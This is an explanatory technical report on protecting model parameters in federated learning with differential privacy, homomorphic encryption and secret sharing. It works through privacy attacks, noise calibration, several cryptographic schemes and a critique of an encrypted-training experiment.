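# Combining differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and secret sharing to protect model parameters in federated learning

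## What the three tools do, and how data can be divided

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several organisations or devices, without collecting the data in one place. Hospitals can build a shared diagnostic model without moving patient files, and a phone maker can improve a keyboard without gathering what people type. The participants exchange model parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. These parameters can reveal a lot about the training records, and this report covers three techniques for protecting that information. Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing hide parameters while machines compute on them. Differential privacy adds random noise to limit what anyone can infer from the parameters that are eventually revealed.

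### One round of training

Most systems use federated averaging, or FedAvg. *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual round. A server sends the current parameters to the participants, or clients. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends back its new parameters or, equivalently, the change in them, called its update. The server averages what it receives and starts the next round from the average.

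Clients with more data usually count for more. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, write the new parameters as

θ = Σ (n_c / n) · θ_c

where θ_c is what client c sends, n_c is its number of records and n is the total over the clients in that round. If a hospital with 3,000 records proposes 0.4 for some weight and a clinic with 1,000 records proposes 0.8, the new value is 0.5. The server's whole job is a weighted sum, and that is why the cryptography below fits federated learning so well.

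In a simpler variant, FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient on one batch of records and returns it. A gradient is the list of small changes to the parameters that would reduce the model's error fastest. FedSGD needs more rounds than FedAvg, and its updates are easier to attack.

### Rows, columns or both

The round above assumes that every client can train the whole model alone. Whether they can depends on how the data is divided. For example, a table might list four bank customers, numbered 1 to 4, and three facts about each: payments made last month, credit score, and whether any payment was fraudulent. The fraud column is the label, which the model should learn to predict.

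| Division | Bank A holds | Bank B holds | Another party holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | All three columns for customers 1 and 2 | All three columns for customers 3 and 4 | Nothing |
| Vertical | Payments and fraud labels for customers 1 to 4 | Nothing | Credit agency: credit scores for customers 1 to 4 |
| Mixed | Credit scores for customers 1 and 2 | Credit scores for customers 3 and 4 | Payment network: payments and fraud labels for customers 1 to 4 |

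In horizontally partitioned data, each party has different records with the same columns. Each bank's share is a smaller dataset with every column, so each can run FedAvg without consulting the other. NIST's *Data Distribution in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, the source of the three banking scenarios, describes this as the easier case for building a private system.

When data is vertically partitioned, each party holds different columns about the same people. The credit agency cannot train a fraud model alone because it has no labels, and models trained separately on different columns cannot be averaged, so the parties have to cooperate on every record. *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning* (Hayashitani, Mori and Teranishi, 2024) describes the standard procedure, in which the parties first match their records by a common identifier. The parties without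 labels then run their columns through their own parts of the model and send the intermediate results to the label holder, which computes the error and returns gradients. Even before training starts, plain matching reveals to each party which of its customers the other also has.

A payment network faces the mixed case when it wants to add the banks' account data to its own transactions. For each payment, it must find out which bank holds the account, then link the payment to the account without showing the network or the bank the other's data. Organisers in the US and UK set this problem as one track of a prize competition on privacy technology.

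### What updates and finished parameters give away

Gradient inversion is an attack that rebuilds training records from an update, and its simplest form needs only division. Suppose the first layer of a neural network connects every input to every neuron, and each neuron outputs zero unless its input sum is positive (a ReLU layer). If a single record x activates a neuron, the gradient for that neuron's weights is c·x and the gradient for its constant term is c, for some number c. For example, if the record is (3, 5) and c is 0.2, the client sends (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2, and anyone who sees these values can recover the record exactly by dividing the first by the second.

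Batches of many records blur this, because several records usually activate the same neuron and their contributions add up. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that looks for a neuron that only one record activated, recovers that record, and subtracts its contribution from the whole gradient. This leaves other neurons with a single record each, and the attack repeats the process. An attacker who only observed an honestly trained network recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. An earlier attack recovered about half of a batch of 100, and only by tampering with the network. The new result applies to FedSGD gradients and to networks with the kind of first layer just described, so it doesn't carry over directly to a FedAvg client that takes many training steps before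 sending its update. Still, attacks are reaching more settings. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks on large batches, on updates collected over several rounds, and on language models, where the aim is to recover private text.

Hiding the updates is not enough, because the finished model also leaks information about its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone with the model tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data, often by checking whether the model's error on that record is suspiciously low. If the model was trained on the patients of an HIV clinic, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Some attacks recover parts of the training data itself. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), published by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation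 (CDEI), shows training images that researchers reconstructed from a finished classifier's parameters, and passages of training text that others extracted from the language model GPT-2.

These two routes require different protections. Input privacy means that nobody learns anything from the computation beyond its agreed output. Output privacy means that the agreed output reveals little about any one record or client. A system can have perfect input privacy and no output privacy. For example, if two hospitals compute the exact sum of their updates under flawless encryption, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's.

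### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the strongest known form of output privacy. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In words, adding or removing one record barely changes how likely any outcome is. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much change the guarantee permits. If δ is zero and an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's record is in the data, the attacker can be at most 73% sure after seeing the output when ε is 1. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, which is a weak guarantee. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) report in *How to DP-fy ML* that simple statistics usually achieve an ε below 1, while practitioners commonly accept values up to 10 for deep learning.

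δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that break the ε limit. In the worst case, it is the probability that a given record is fully exposed, so it should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. With 100,000 records and a δ of 10⁻⁶, the expected number of exposed records is at most 0.1.

How much noise does this take? That depends on the sensitivity of the quantity to be released, which is the most that one record can change it:

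Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖

with the maximum running over all pairs of neighbouring datasets and the bars denoting ordinary vector length. A count of patients has sensitivity 1. A sum of gradients has no limit, since one odd record can produce an enormous gradient. Clipping imposes a limit by shrinking any vector g that is longer than a chosen bound C:

g → g · min(1, C / ‖g‖).

With C = 5, the vector (6, 8), whose length is 10, becomes (3, 4). Adding or removing one record can now move the sum by at most 5. Clipping somewhat distorts the sum, because it shrinks the contributions of the records that would have changed the model most.

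The Gaussian mechanism then adds bell-shaped random noise to every coordinate. For ε below 1, the classical rule sets its standard deviation at

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For a count with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ this gives about 9.7. On a total of 10,000 patients nobody would notice; on a total of 12 the answer is useless. Privacy of this kind is cheap for large groups and expensive for small ones. The classical rule is also somewhat wasteful. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, derives the exact relation, which holds for every ε:

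δ = Q((ε − ρ)/√(2ρ)) − e^ε · Q((ε + ρ)/√(2ρ)), with ρ = Δ²/(2σ²),

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

Each training round releases some information, and the privacy losses add up. Steinke gives the example of an employer who regularly sees a count of staff in cancer treatment. Each count is harmless on its own, but if the number rises by one on the day a new person starts, the two counts together reveal that the new person is in treatment. Composition is the rule for adding up these losses. In its basic form, the ε and δ of the combined release are the sums of the individual values, so a hundred rounds at ε = 0.1 give ε = 10. Gaussian noise allows a tighter total, because the quantity ρ in the exact formula adds up from round to round. Keeping the total fixed over a hundred rounds then requires ten times as much noise, rather than the hundred times required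 under basic composition.

Once an output is differentially private, further calculation on it, called post-processing, cannot weaken the guarantee, provided that the calculation does not go back to the data. It therefore matters whether noise is added to a model's predictions or to its parameters. POSEIDON, a system that trains a model entirely under encryption, would add noise to each prediction, so each query would use up more of the privacy budget. Yıldırım and colleagues add noise once, to the finished parameters, so anyone can then query the model as often as they like without using more of the budget.

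A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as "one record", the privacy unit. Record-level privacy hides whether a single row is present, while client-level privacy hides everything one client contributed. On phones, where each client is a person with thousands of typed sentences, client-level privacy is the natural choice, since hiding one sentence does little for someone who typed the same secret fifty times. For hospitals, record-level privacy tends to fit better because patients need the protection, and in a scheme with five hospitals, noise large enough to mask an entire hospital would overwhelm the result. A row may still cover less than one person's data. In a table of payments, for example, it may be one transaction rather than one customer, a narrower unit covered by NIST's *event-level privacy* glossary entry.

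A guarantee for single records also extends to groups of records, but it becomes much weaker. If each user contributes at most k records, record-level (ε, δ) implies user-level (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ). In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues with k = 20, a reasonable record-level ε of 2 with δ = 10⁻²⁴ becomes a user-level ε of 40 with δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is almost no guarantee. They also warn that papers define neighbouring datasets differently. Some add or remove a record, while others replace one record with another, and a guarantee under replacement is about twice as strong for the same ε. Two values of ε are comparable only when they use the same unit (record or user) and the same definition of neighbouring datasets.

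### Homomorphic encryption

Ordinary encryption protects data in transit and in storage, but a server must decrypt the data before computing on it. Homomorphic encryption lets the server do arithmetic directly on the encrypted numbers, called ciphertexts, and addition is enough for federated averaging.

Paillier is the classic additive scheme. The public key is N, a product of two large secret primes. To encrypt a whole number m, a client picks a random r and computes

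c = (1 + N)^m · r^N mod N²

where "mod" means taking the remainder after division. The random r makes the same number look different each time. *FedCAPrivacy* (2025), which describes a federated system that uses Paillier, states the property that counts: multiplying two ciphertexts gives a ciphertext of the sum. With the toy key N = 15, the number 2 can encrypt to 158 and the number 4 to 223. Their product modulo 225 is 134, and 134 decrypts to 6. Raising a ciphertext to the power k multiplies the hidden number by k, and this takes care of the weights in a weighted average. Multiplying two hidden numbers by each other is beyond the scheme. So is long-term safety, if large quantum computers arrive, since they could factor N; *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) gives this as Paillier's weakness.

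Newer schemes rely on problems about high-dimensional lattices, which cryptographers believe are hard for quantum computers too. They hide the message with a small random error that only the key holder can remove, and they support both addition and multiplication. They also pack thousands of values into one ciphertext, which suits long lists of parameters. BFV and CKKS are the most common in federated learning. BFV computes on whole numbers, and decryption gives the exact answer as long as the accumulated error stays below a threshold. CKKS computes on fractions and leaves a little of the error in the result, so 0.5 may come back as 0.5000001, an inaccuracy that machine-learning engineers usually accept.

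That leaves the question of who holds the key. If all clients share one secret key, a single client in league with the server can decrypt everybody's updates. A separate key holder solves this only if that party never colludes with the server, and NIST notes that such a party is hard to find in many settings. Threshold decryption avoids both arrangements by splitting the key. Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González (2026), in *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, spell out the steps for BFV and CKKS:

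1. Each client i draws its own secret key s_i. The effective key is the sum s of all of them, which no one ever computes.
2. The clients jointly produce one public key, and each encrypts its update with it.
3. The server adds the ciphertexts. The result is a pair (c₀, c₁), built so that c₀ + c₁·s equals the scaled sum of the updates plus a small error.
4. Each client publishes c₁·s_i plus some fresh random noise. Adding all of these to c₀ yields the sum.

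The noise in step 4 protects the key. Without it, decrypted results can reveal the ciphertext's internal error, and an attacker with enough of these errors can work out the key using linear algebra. This noise can't be counted as differential privacy without a separate proof. In this version every client must take part in decryption, so the round halts if one drops out. Other versions need only a set number of clients.

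### Secret sharing

Secret sharing splits a number into pieces instead of encrypting it. To share a number between two servers, a client picks a random number as one piece and chooses the other so that the two add up to the secret, modulo some fixed number. Either piece alone is random and reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power its holder has.

Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 9 and want two servers to find the total, modulo 101.

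| | Piece for server 1 | Piece for server 2 | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client with 5 | 62 | 44 | 106 mod 101 = 5 |
| Client with 7 | 18 | 90 | 108 mod 101 = 7 |
| Client with 9 | 77 | 33 | 110 mod 101 = 9 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 56 | 66 | 122 mod 101 = 21 |

Each server adds up its own column without communicating with the other. They combine their totals only at the end, adding 56 and 66 modulo 101 to get 21, which is 5 + 7 + 9. The modulus has to be larger than any total that can occur, or the answer wraps round. Neither server sees a client's value as long as the two do not share their data, and the scheme's security depends entirely on that condition.

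Products are harder. If the servers hold pieces a₁, a₂ of one number and b₁, b₂ of another, the product is

(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

and the two middle terms mix pieces from different servers. The usual remedy, due to the cryptographer Donald Beaver, uses random numbers prepared beforehand. The servers hold pieces of a random u, a random v and their product uv. To multiply a by b they reveal d = a − u and e = b − v, which look random because u and v are, and then use

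ab = uv + d·v + e·u + d·e.

Each server can compute its piece of the right-hand side alone. To multiply 5 by 7 with u = 20 and v = 30, the servers reveal 86 and 78 (−15 and −23 modulo 101), and the formula returns 35. Every such product uses up one prepared triple and requires the servers to exchange messages. Averaging updates involves no products of hidden numbers, so it requires almost none of this work, whereas training a whole model on shared data involves millions of such products.

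In additive sharing, losing one share loses the secret. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme avoids this by using polynomials. To share 5 so that any two of three servers can recover it, the client picks a random line that equals 5 at x = 0, say 5 + 3x modulo 101, and gives the servers its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Two points determine a line, so any two servers can recover the 5. A single point is equally consistent with every possible secret. For a threshold of t servers, the client uses a polynomial of degree t − 1. The servers can add shared secrets without communicating, because the sum of two lines is a line. Multiplying two lines gives a parabola, which takes three points to determine, so as in additive sharing, multiplication requires communication: the servers must exchange fresh shares to bring the degree back down.

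### Why one tool is not enough

Encryption and secret sharing change who sees the intermediate numbers, but they don't change the result. If a protocol ends by revealing exact parameters, an attacker who obtains them can do anything with them that would have been possible after unencrypted training, so membership inference succeeds just as often. Fu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, make this point about both homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation, and Morona-Mínguez and colleagues make it about exact schemes such as BFV.

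Using noise alone has a different problem. Suppose 100 clients take part and the sum of their clipped updates needs noise of standard deviation σ. The variances of independent noise add, so each client needs to add only σ/10. But a server that receives the updates one by one sees each of them with only that σ/10 of noise, which is far too little to protect it. Clients that distrust the server can each add the full σ, but then the sum carries noise of 10σ, ten times what the released model required.

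Yıldırım and colleagues measured the difference on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. When clients added noise to every update and used no encryption, the final model had a test loss (average error, where lower is better) of 2.37. When training was encrypted and noise was added only to the released model, the loss was 1.09. The estimated ε was also lower, at 4.32 compared with 7.26, but both estimates are based on how well a simulated attack did, and a stronger attack could raise them.

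## Deciding who may see the model parameters, and when

The first design decision is who may see readable parameters, and when during training. Encryption and secret sharing protect the parameters only from people who aren't meant to receive them. Limiting what the intended recipients can infer requires differential privacy noise, so a builder starts by listing everyone who could observe the parameters.

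### Who sees what

The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) sorts attackers by where they gain access to a system. The table below applies this approach to federated averaging with no protection. It assumes honest-but-curious observers, who follow the protocol but try to infer what they can from everything they see. Secure aggregation, which appears in the first row, lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' updates.

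| Observer | What it sees without protection | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Every client's update, and the average | Secure aggregation hides single updates; encryption under a key the server lacks also hides the sum |
| One client | The current model in each round it joins | Training on encrypted parameters, or noise |
| Several clients together | The same models, and what remains of the average after they subtract their own updates | Noise that the group did not draw |
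| Server and clients together | All of the above, and any noise the server drew | A key share and noise from at least one honest client |
| Engineers and analysts | Models from several training runs | Access rules, and one privacy budget for all runs |
| Users of the finished model | Predictions, or the parameters themselves | Noise |

If two hospitals receive the exact sum of their updates, either can subtract its own to find the other's. Four of five clients can likewise find the fifth client's update by pooling their own updates and subtracting them from the sum.

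A model inside a phone app is effectively public. It may be installed on hundreds of millions of devices, and anyone with full control of one of them can read the parameters.

A tester can also use the list to choose what to attack. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a system for medical institutions and applies the same membership inference attack to each observer's view. One test attacks the separate results that a coordinator would see without secure aggregation, and another attacks the merged result that is still visible when secure aggregation is used.

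### Opening the parameters in every round

Under the simplest policy, clients receive readable parameters at the start of each round, and secure aggregation hides their individual updates. Clients train at normal speed, and everyone can check whether the model is improving.

*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a group of pharmaceutical companies that see the combined model, while the server does not. A company can still run a membership inference attack to find out whether someone trained on a particular compound, but it can't tell who did as long as every company takes part in every round. If a company leaves and the compound's traces disappear from the next model, the others know whose compound it was. The project relied on legal agreements as well as secure aggregation, and accepted the remaining risk.

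When federated learning runs on phones, different clients take part in each round, and the server can use this to learn about individual clients. Suppose clients A, B and C each propose the same value every time, and the server sees only the sums, which are 12 for A and B, 16 for B and C, and 14 for A and C. These add up to 42 and count each client twice, so the total for all three clients is 21. Subtracting each sum from 21 gives C = 9, A = 5 and B = 7. Real updates change from round to round, but a server that knows who took part can still estimate each client's average update by least squares. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes this attack and a sharper version that separates only the features of the updates that a membership inference attack needs.

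This policy therefore needs noise in every round as well as secure aggregation. *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which each client adds a little noise to its update before aggregation. The privacy budget has to cover all the rounds together. Standard privacy accounting assumes that an attacker sees every intermediate model, which is true under this policy.

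### Hiding the parameters until one noisy release

The second policy keeps the parameters encrypted or secret-shared throughout training, and the participants reveal only a noisy final model. An attacker sees one model instead of hundreds, so it seems ε should be much smaller. Whether anyone can prove this depends on where the noise is added and the type of model.

When noise is added at every training step, the standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which clips each record's gradient, sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. For some convex problems, in which the error surface is a single bowl, researchers have proved smaller values of ε when only the final model is released. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a non-convex loss function that stores the evidence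 from every earlier step in the current parameters. For this function, the final model leaks exactly as much as all the intermediate models combined.

The counterexample rules out a general theorem that hiding the intermediate models lowers ε. Nobody would train a real model with its loss function, and attacks on the final models of ordinary networks usually find much less leakage than the theory allows. But unless a builder can prove a smaller ε for the particular model, the ε to report is the one for an attacker who saw every round.

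The alternative is to train without noise and add all of it to the final parameters. For simple models this comes with a proof. Van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, use the following bound for linear classifiers with a strictly convex loss:

Δ ≤ 2K / (Nλ)

where N is the number of records, λ is the strength of the penalty on large parameters, and K limits how steeply the loss can change. Every input must have length at most 1. For logistic regression with several classes, K is √2. With 10,000 records and λ = 0.01, replacing one record moves the whole parameter vector by at most 0.028. The classical Gaussian rule at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ then asks for noise of about 0.27 on each parameter, or 0.0027 with a million records. The bound applies to the exact minimum of the loss, so an encrypted run that stops early needs an extra allowance. Neural networks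 don't meet the conditions at all.

### Releasing only predictions

The third policy never opens the model. POSEIDON, the system that Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues (2020) present in *POSEIDON*, trains neural networks this way, using CKKS encryption and a key split among all the parties. Training runs as follows:

1. The parties set up a joint public key, as for threshold decryption, and one of them encrypts the starting parameters.
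2. That party sends the encrypted parameters to the others. Each party computes gradients by combining its own readable records with the encrypted parameters, so the gradients come out encrypted too.
3. The parties add up the encrypted gradients, and the first party uses the sum to update the encrypted model. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

CKKS can only add and multiply, so polynomials replace functions such as ReLU. Each multiplication also reduces the number of further multiplications a ciphertext can support, so the parties must regularly refresh the ciphertexts together, which is called bootstrapping.

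To get a prediction, a user encrypts an input under the joint public key. One party runs it through the encrypted model, and all the parties then convert the result so that it can be decrypted only with the user's key. Even if all parties but one collude, they cannot read the model or the remaining party's data. However, every party has to be online for every prediction.

It is hard to know when to stop training a model whose parameters are encrypted. Sav and colleagues suggest decrypting only the average error on validation records, which the parties set aside for testing, and they expect negligible leakage if there are enough of these records. One validation record among 10,000 can change an error rate by at most 0.0001, but this bound doesn't apply to training records, which affect the error through the whole model.

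The predictions leak information too. Sav and colleagues exclude attacks on predictions from their threat model. They propose limiting the number of queries or adding noise to the answers, and leave how much noise to add as an open problem.

Each noisy answer uses up some of the privacy budget because it is calculated from the exact model with fresh noise. A user who asked the same question 100 times and averaged the answers would reduce the noise to a tenth. If a noisy model is released instead, its noise is fixed, so repeating a question gives the same answer and reveals nothing new. Predictions from that model use no further budget because they are all post-processing of a single release.

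Composition puts numbers on the difference. For k answers that each satisfy ε₀, a tighter rule than simple addition gives a total of

ε = ε₀ · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + k · ε₀ · (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1)

where δ′ is an extra failure probability. To answer 10,000 queries within a total ε of 1, simple addition allows each answer an ε of 0.0001. The tighter rule, with δ′ = 10⁻⁵, allows about 0.002. That is twenty times more, but each answer still needs a great deal of noise.

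Van der Maaten and Hannun measured how many queries it takes for this to matter. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they compared a network trained with DP-SGD against a group of ordinary networks that voted on each answer with some randomness. At ε = 1, the DP-SGD network was more accurate once the system had to answer about five queries. For linear models on handwritten digits with δ = 0, the crossover came at about 80 queries. Neither approach worked well on the photographs, where even at ε = 5 the best private network was at least 30% less accurate than the ordinary one.

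Newer methods use the privacy budget more efficiently. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (2026) builds on a voting scheme in which a query uses up budget only when the vote is close, so a service can answer many more queries if few of them produce close votes.

In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) go further by changing the definition of privacy. They answer a million CIFAR-10 queries with 87.79% accuracy and prove that no membership inference attack can be right more than 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike differential privacy, their guarantee assumes a known distribution of possible training sets, such as one in which each candidate record had an even chance of inclusion. They set the noise by measuring how much predictions vary between possible training sets, so the parties in a system like POSEIDON would have to train and query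 many encrypted models.

Zhu and colleagues also found a way to avoid the query limit when suitable public data exists. They used 210,000 private answers to label public images and trained a new model on those labels. This model reached 91.86% accuracy, and the owner can publish it for unlimited use.

### An experiment with encrypted training

In the FEMNIST comparison by Yıldırım and colleagues, each writer acted as one client, and a small neural network learned to recognise 62 characters. The researchers took 188 writers, selected 100 for training, and had the server pick five of those at random in each of 500 rounds. They tested three designs:

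- **Noise in every round:** each selected client trains on readable parameters and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to its result. The next round starts from the noisy average. This design uses no encryption.
- **Encrypted training with inspection:** clients train on encrypted parameters. In chosen rounds the server adds noise to a copy of the model, and the clients jointly decrypt the copy. Training continues from the original, without noise.
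- **Encrypted training with one release:** the clients decrypt nothing until the end, when the server adds noise to the final model.

The researchers matched the noise on each published model across the designs. With equal amounts of data per client, it comes to σ/√5 on every parameter. After 500 rounds the results were:

| σ | Design | Test loss | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Noise in every round | 1.00 | 9.13 |
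| 0.02 | Encrypted, inspected in every round | 0.86 | 8.43 |
| 0.02 | Encrypted, one release | 0.86 | 6.02 |
| 0.07 | Noise in every round | 2.37 | 7.26 |
| 0.07 | Encrypted, one release | 1.09 | 4.32 |

A loss of 2.37 roughly means that the model gives the right character a probability of 9%, and a loss of 1.09 means 34%. Uniform guessing would give 1.6%. The accuracy gap is large at the higher noise level because the first design keeps training on parameters disturbed by earlier noise, while the encrypted designs never train on noisy parameters.

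ε is lower for two reasons. First, in the first design the attackers can isolate a noisy copy of a client's update in each round it takes part in, about 25 of the 500, while with one release they get a single model. Second, the noise on one client's contribution is larger in the encrypted designs, with a variance of 5σ² instead of σ², because the server draws the noise and the other clients can't subtract any of it.

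Inspecting the model in every round removes most of this advantage. The model changes little late in training, so an attacker can average many noisy copies to remove much of the noise. Yıldırım and colleagues found lower leakage estimates with less frequent inspections, and warn that in other settings, inspecting every round could leak more than the design without encryption.

### How far the result can be trusted

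Each estimate of ε comes from simulated attacks in which the attacker knows everyone's data except one client's, and has to decide which of two candidate datasets that client used. Differential privacy limits the accuracy of any such attack:

(false positive rate) + e^ε · (false negative rate) ≥ 1 − δ

and the same holds with the two rates swapped. If both rates are 10%, ε must be at least 2.2. An attack can therefore show only that ε is at least some value.

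The estimation method comes from an earlier paper by the same group, Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2025), *MCMC for Bayesian estimation of Differential Privacy from Membership Inference Attacks*. It treats the strength of the attack as unknown and estimates it together with ε, starting from prior assumptions about both. This is more cautious than assuming the attack is the best possible one, but it still doesn't give a guarantee. In the 2025 tests, handwritten-digit models released without added noise, which had no proven differential privacy, got a 90% interval for ε of 5.52 to 10.52. Both 9.13 and 6.02 lie inside that interval, though the comparison is rough because the data and the privacy unit were different. The FEMNIST figures are therefore better evidence for how the designs rank than for how much protection any of them gives.

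A proof would also need a limit on each client's influence, and the 2026 experiment has none. The printed algorithms don't clip updates, and the appendix doesn't add clipping. At σ = 0.07, the noise on the released model is about 0.031 per parameter. For this noise to give ε = 4.32 with δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact Gaussian formula requires that replacing one client's data never move the whole vector of about 870,000 parameters by more than roughly 0.031.

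Clipping the updates would not be enough to fix the single-release design, because one client's early update changes the model that everyone else then trains on, and its effect can grow over 500 rounds. The builder could instead clip the final parameter vector to a maximum length C, but replacing one client could still move the vector by up to 2C. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise on each parameter would then be about 19 times C, the maximum length of the entire vector. The established way to prove differential privacy for a neural network is to clip and add noise in every round, even when nobody sees the intermediate models. This brings back the noisy training that the encrypted designs avoid, and probably much of the accuracy loss.

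The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the design without encryption, because that design doesn't use secure aggregation. Its server sees every noisy update separately, whereas if it saw only the sum, the noise of all five clients would mask each update. Secure aggregation alone wouldn't help against four colluding clients, because they could subtract their own updates and noise from the sum. But the trusted server could add its noise to an encrypted sum of the updates in every round while clients kept training with readable parameters. Accuracy would stay about the same as in the unencrypted design, and each client's contribution would get the larger noise, 5σ². Yıldırım and colleagues did not test this less computationally demanding design, so it is unclear how much of the privacy gain requires encrypted training.

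The encrypted designs depend on a server that draws the noise honestly and keeps it secret. If the server colludes with all but one of the clients, they can subtract the noise from the released model and recover the remaining client's contribution exactly. In their appendix, Yıldırım and colleagues instead have all 100 clients contribute encrypted noise, including those sitting out the round. If everyone else colludes, only the honest client's share of the noise remains, and the variance protecting its contribution falls from 5σ² to 0.05σ². The design without encryption keeps σ² in the same situation, twenty times as much, though it exposes the client's updates more often. The paper gives no estimates of ε for this case, so the ranking in the table may not hold if the server is dishonest.

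Finally, Yıldırım and colleagues did not run the training under encryption, because their estimates required 4,000 complete training runs and training one network on CIFAR-10 can take up to a week that way. They trained on readable parameters and checked the effect of encryption separately, by simulating CKKS errors and replacing functions such as ReLU with approximations. The loss rose slightly in early rounds and hardly at all later. This supports the accuracy figures but doesn't show that the protocol would run smoothly. Decryption and the joint bootstrapping that the simulation borrows from POSEIDON both need all 100 key holders, so the 95 clients who are not training in a given round would still have to be online.

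## Choosing where the noise is added and who generates it

The amount of noise a system needs depends on where the noise is added and who generates it. It can be added at any point from the raw records to the finished parameters. Anyone who knows part of the noise can subtract that part, so the choice of who generates it depends on which parties might collude.

### Where the noise enters

The earliest place to add noise is the data itself. Each party adds noise to every record before sending it out or, in a vertical system, to the embedding (the intermediate output) it computes from the record. This is local differential privacy, which Fu and colleagues define by comparing any two possible inputs instead of two neighbouring datasets. All later computation is post-processing, so training can continue indefinitely without further privacy loss. The drawback is lower accuracy. With 10,000 records,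 the average has 100 times as much noise as it would if the noise were added once, to the sum.

Noise can also be added at each gradient step, as in DP-SGD. This works for any model, because clipping bounds the sensitivity regardless of the network. But every step uses some of the privacy budget, so with 1,500 steps, each needs about 39 times as much noise as it would if it were the only one.

Objective perturbation, a less common method, adds the noise to the training objective. The trainer adds a random linear term to the loss and then releases the parameters that exactly minimize the perturbed loss. The privacy proof requires a convex loss, so it covers logistic regression but not neural networks.

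The last place is the finished parameters, and the noise there depends on how far one record can move them. For convex models with a penalty on large parameters, the limit is the bound that van der Maaten and Hannun used, which Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate proved in 2011. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Learning without Distress*, write it as

Δ ≤ 2G / (nλ)

where G is the steepest slope the loss can have on one record, and n and λ are again the number of records and the strength of the penalty. The reason it holds is simple. Replacing one record changes the average gradient by at most 2G/n at any point. At the old minimum the old gradient was zero, so the new gradient there is at most 2G/n. The penalty makes the error surface a bowl whose slope grows by at least λ for each unit of distance from the bottom. The new bottom is therefore at most 2G/(nλ) away.

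A neural network's error surface has many minima and nearly flat regions, so a small gradient doesn't imply that a minimum is close. Because there are many minima, replacing one record can steer training towards a different one. Two networks with very different parameters can also make identical predictions, for example when they have the same neurons in a different order.

One can still bound the change by following the training steps, but the bound is too large to be useful. If the step size is η and the gradient changes at most L times as fast as the parameters, one step can multiply the gap between two training runs by 1 + ηL. With ηL = 0.1, a thousand steps can multiply it by 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴¹. Real training runs drift apart far less, but no known general proof gives a bound small enough to be useful for deep networks.

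### Comparing output noise with gradient noise

Where both methods are available, noise can be added once, at release, or at many steps. Jayaraman and colleagues compared the two methods inside secure multiparty computation, with honest-but-curious parties that each held different records.

In the output method, each party trains its own model to the minimum. The secure computation averages the models, adds Laplace noise (which has a sharper peak than Gaussian noise and allows δ = 0) and reveals the result. In the gradient method, each party computes a gradient on its own records at every step. The secure computation averages these gradients, adds Gaussian noise and reveals the noisy average, which everyone uses for the next step. With m parties of n records each and T steps, the Laplace scale b and the Gaussian standard deviation σ are

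b = 2G / (m·n·λ·ε)  and  σ = G·√(8T·ln(1/δ)) / (m·n·ε).

For 100 parties with 500 records each, λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, noise added after averaging the models has a Laplace scale of 0.008. If each party added noise to its own model before averaging, the noise in the average would have a scale of 0.08. The gradient method gets the same tenfold reduction, which is the square root of the number of parties. For 100 gradient steps, the paper reports noise of 0.00057, calculated without part of its own formula. With δ = 0.001, the full formula gives 0.0030.

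Jayaraman and colleagues tested both methods on two tasks, each with 50,000 training records: detecting denial-of-service attacks in network traffic with logistic regression, and predicting donations by American veterans with linear regression. They set ε to 0.5 and ran 1,500 steps. With the records split among 1,000 parties, both methods performed almost as well on the traffic data as training without noise. The training objective was worse by around 0.001, and the accuracy loss was on the order of 0.0001.

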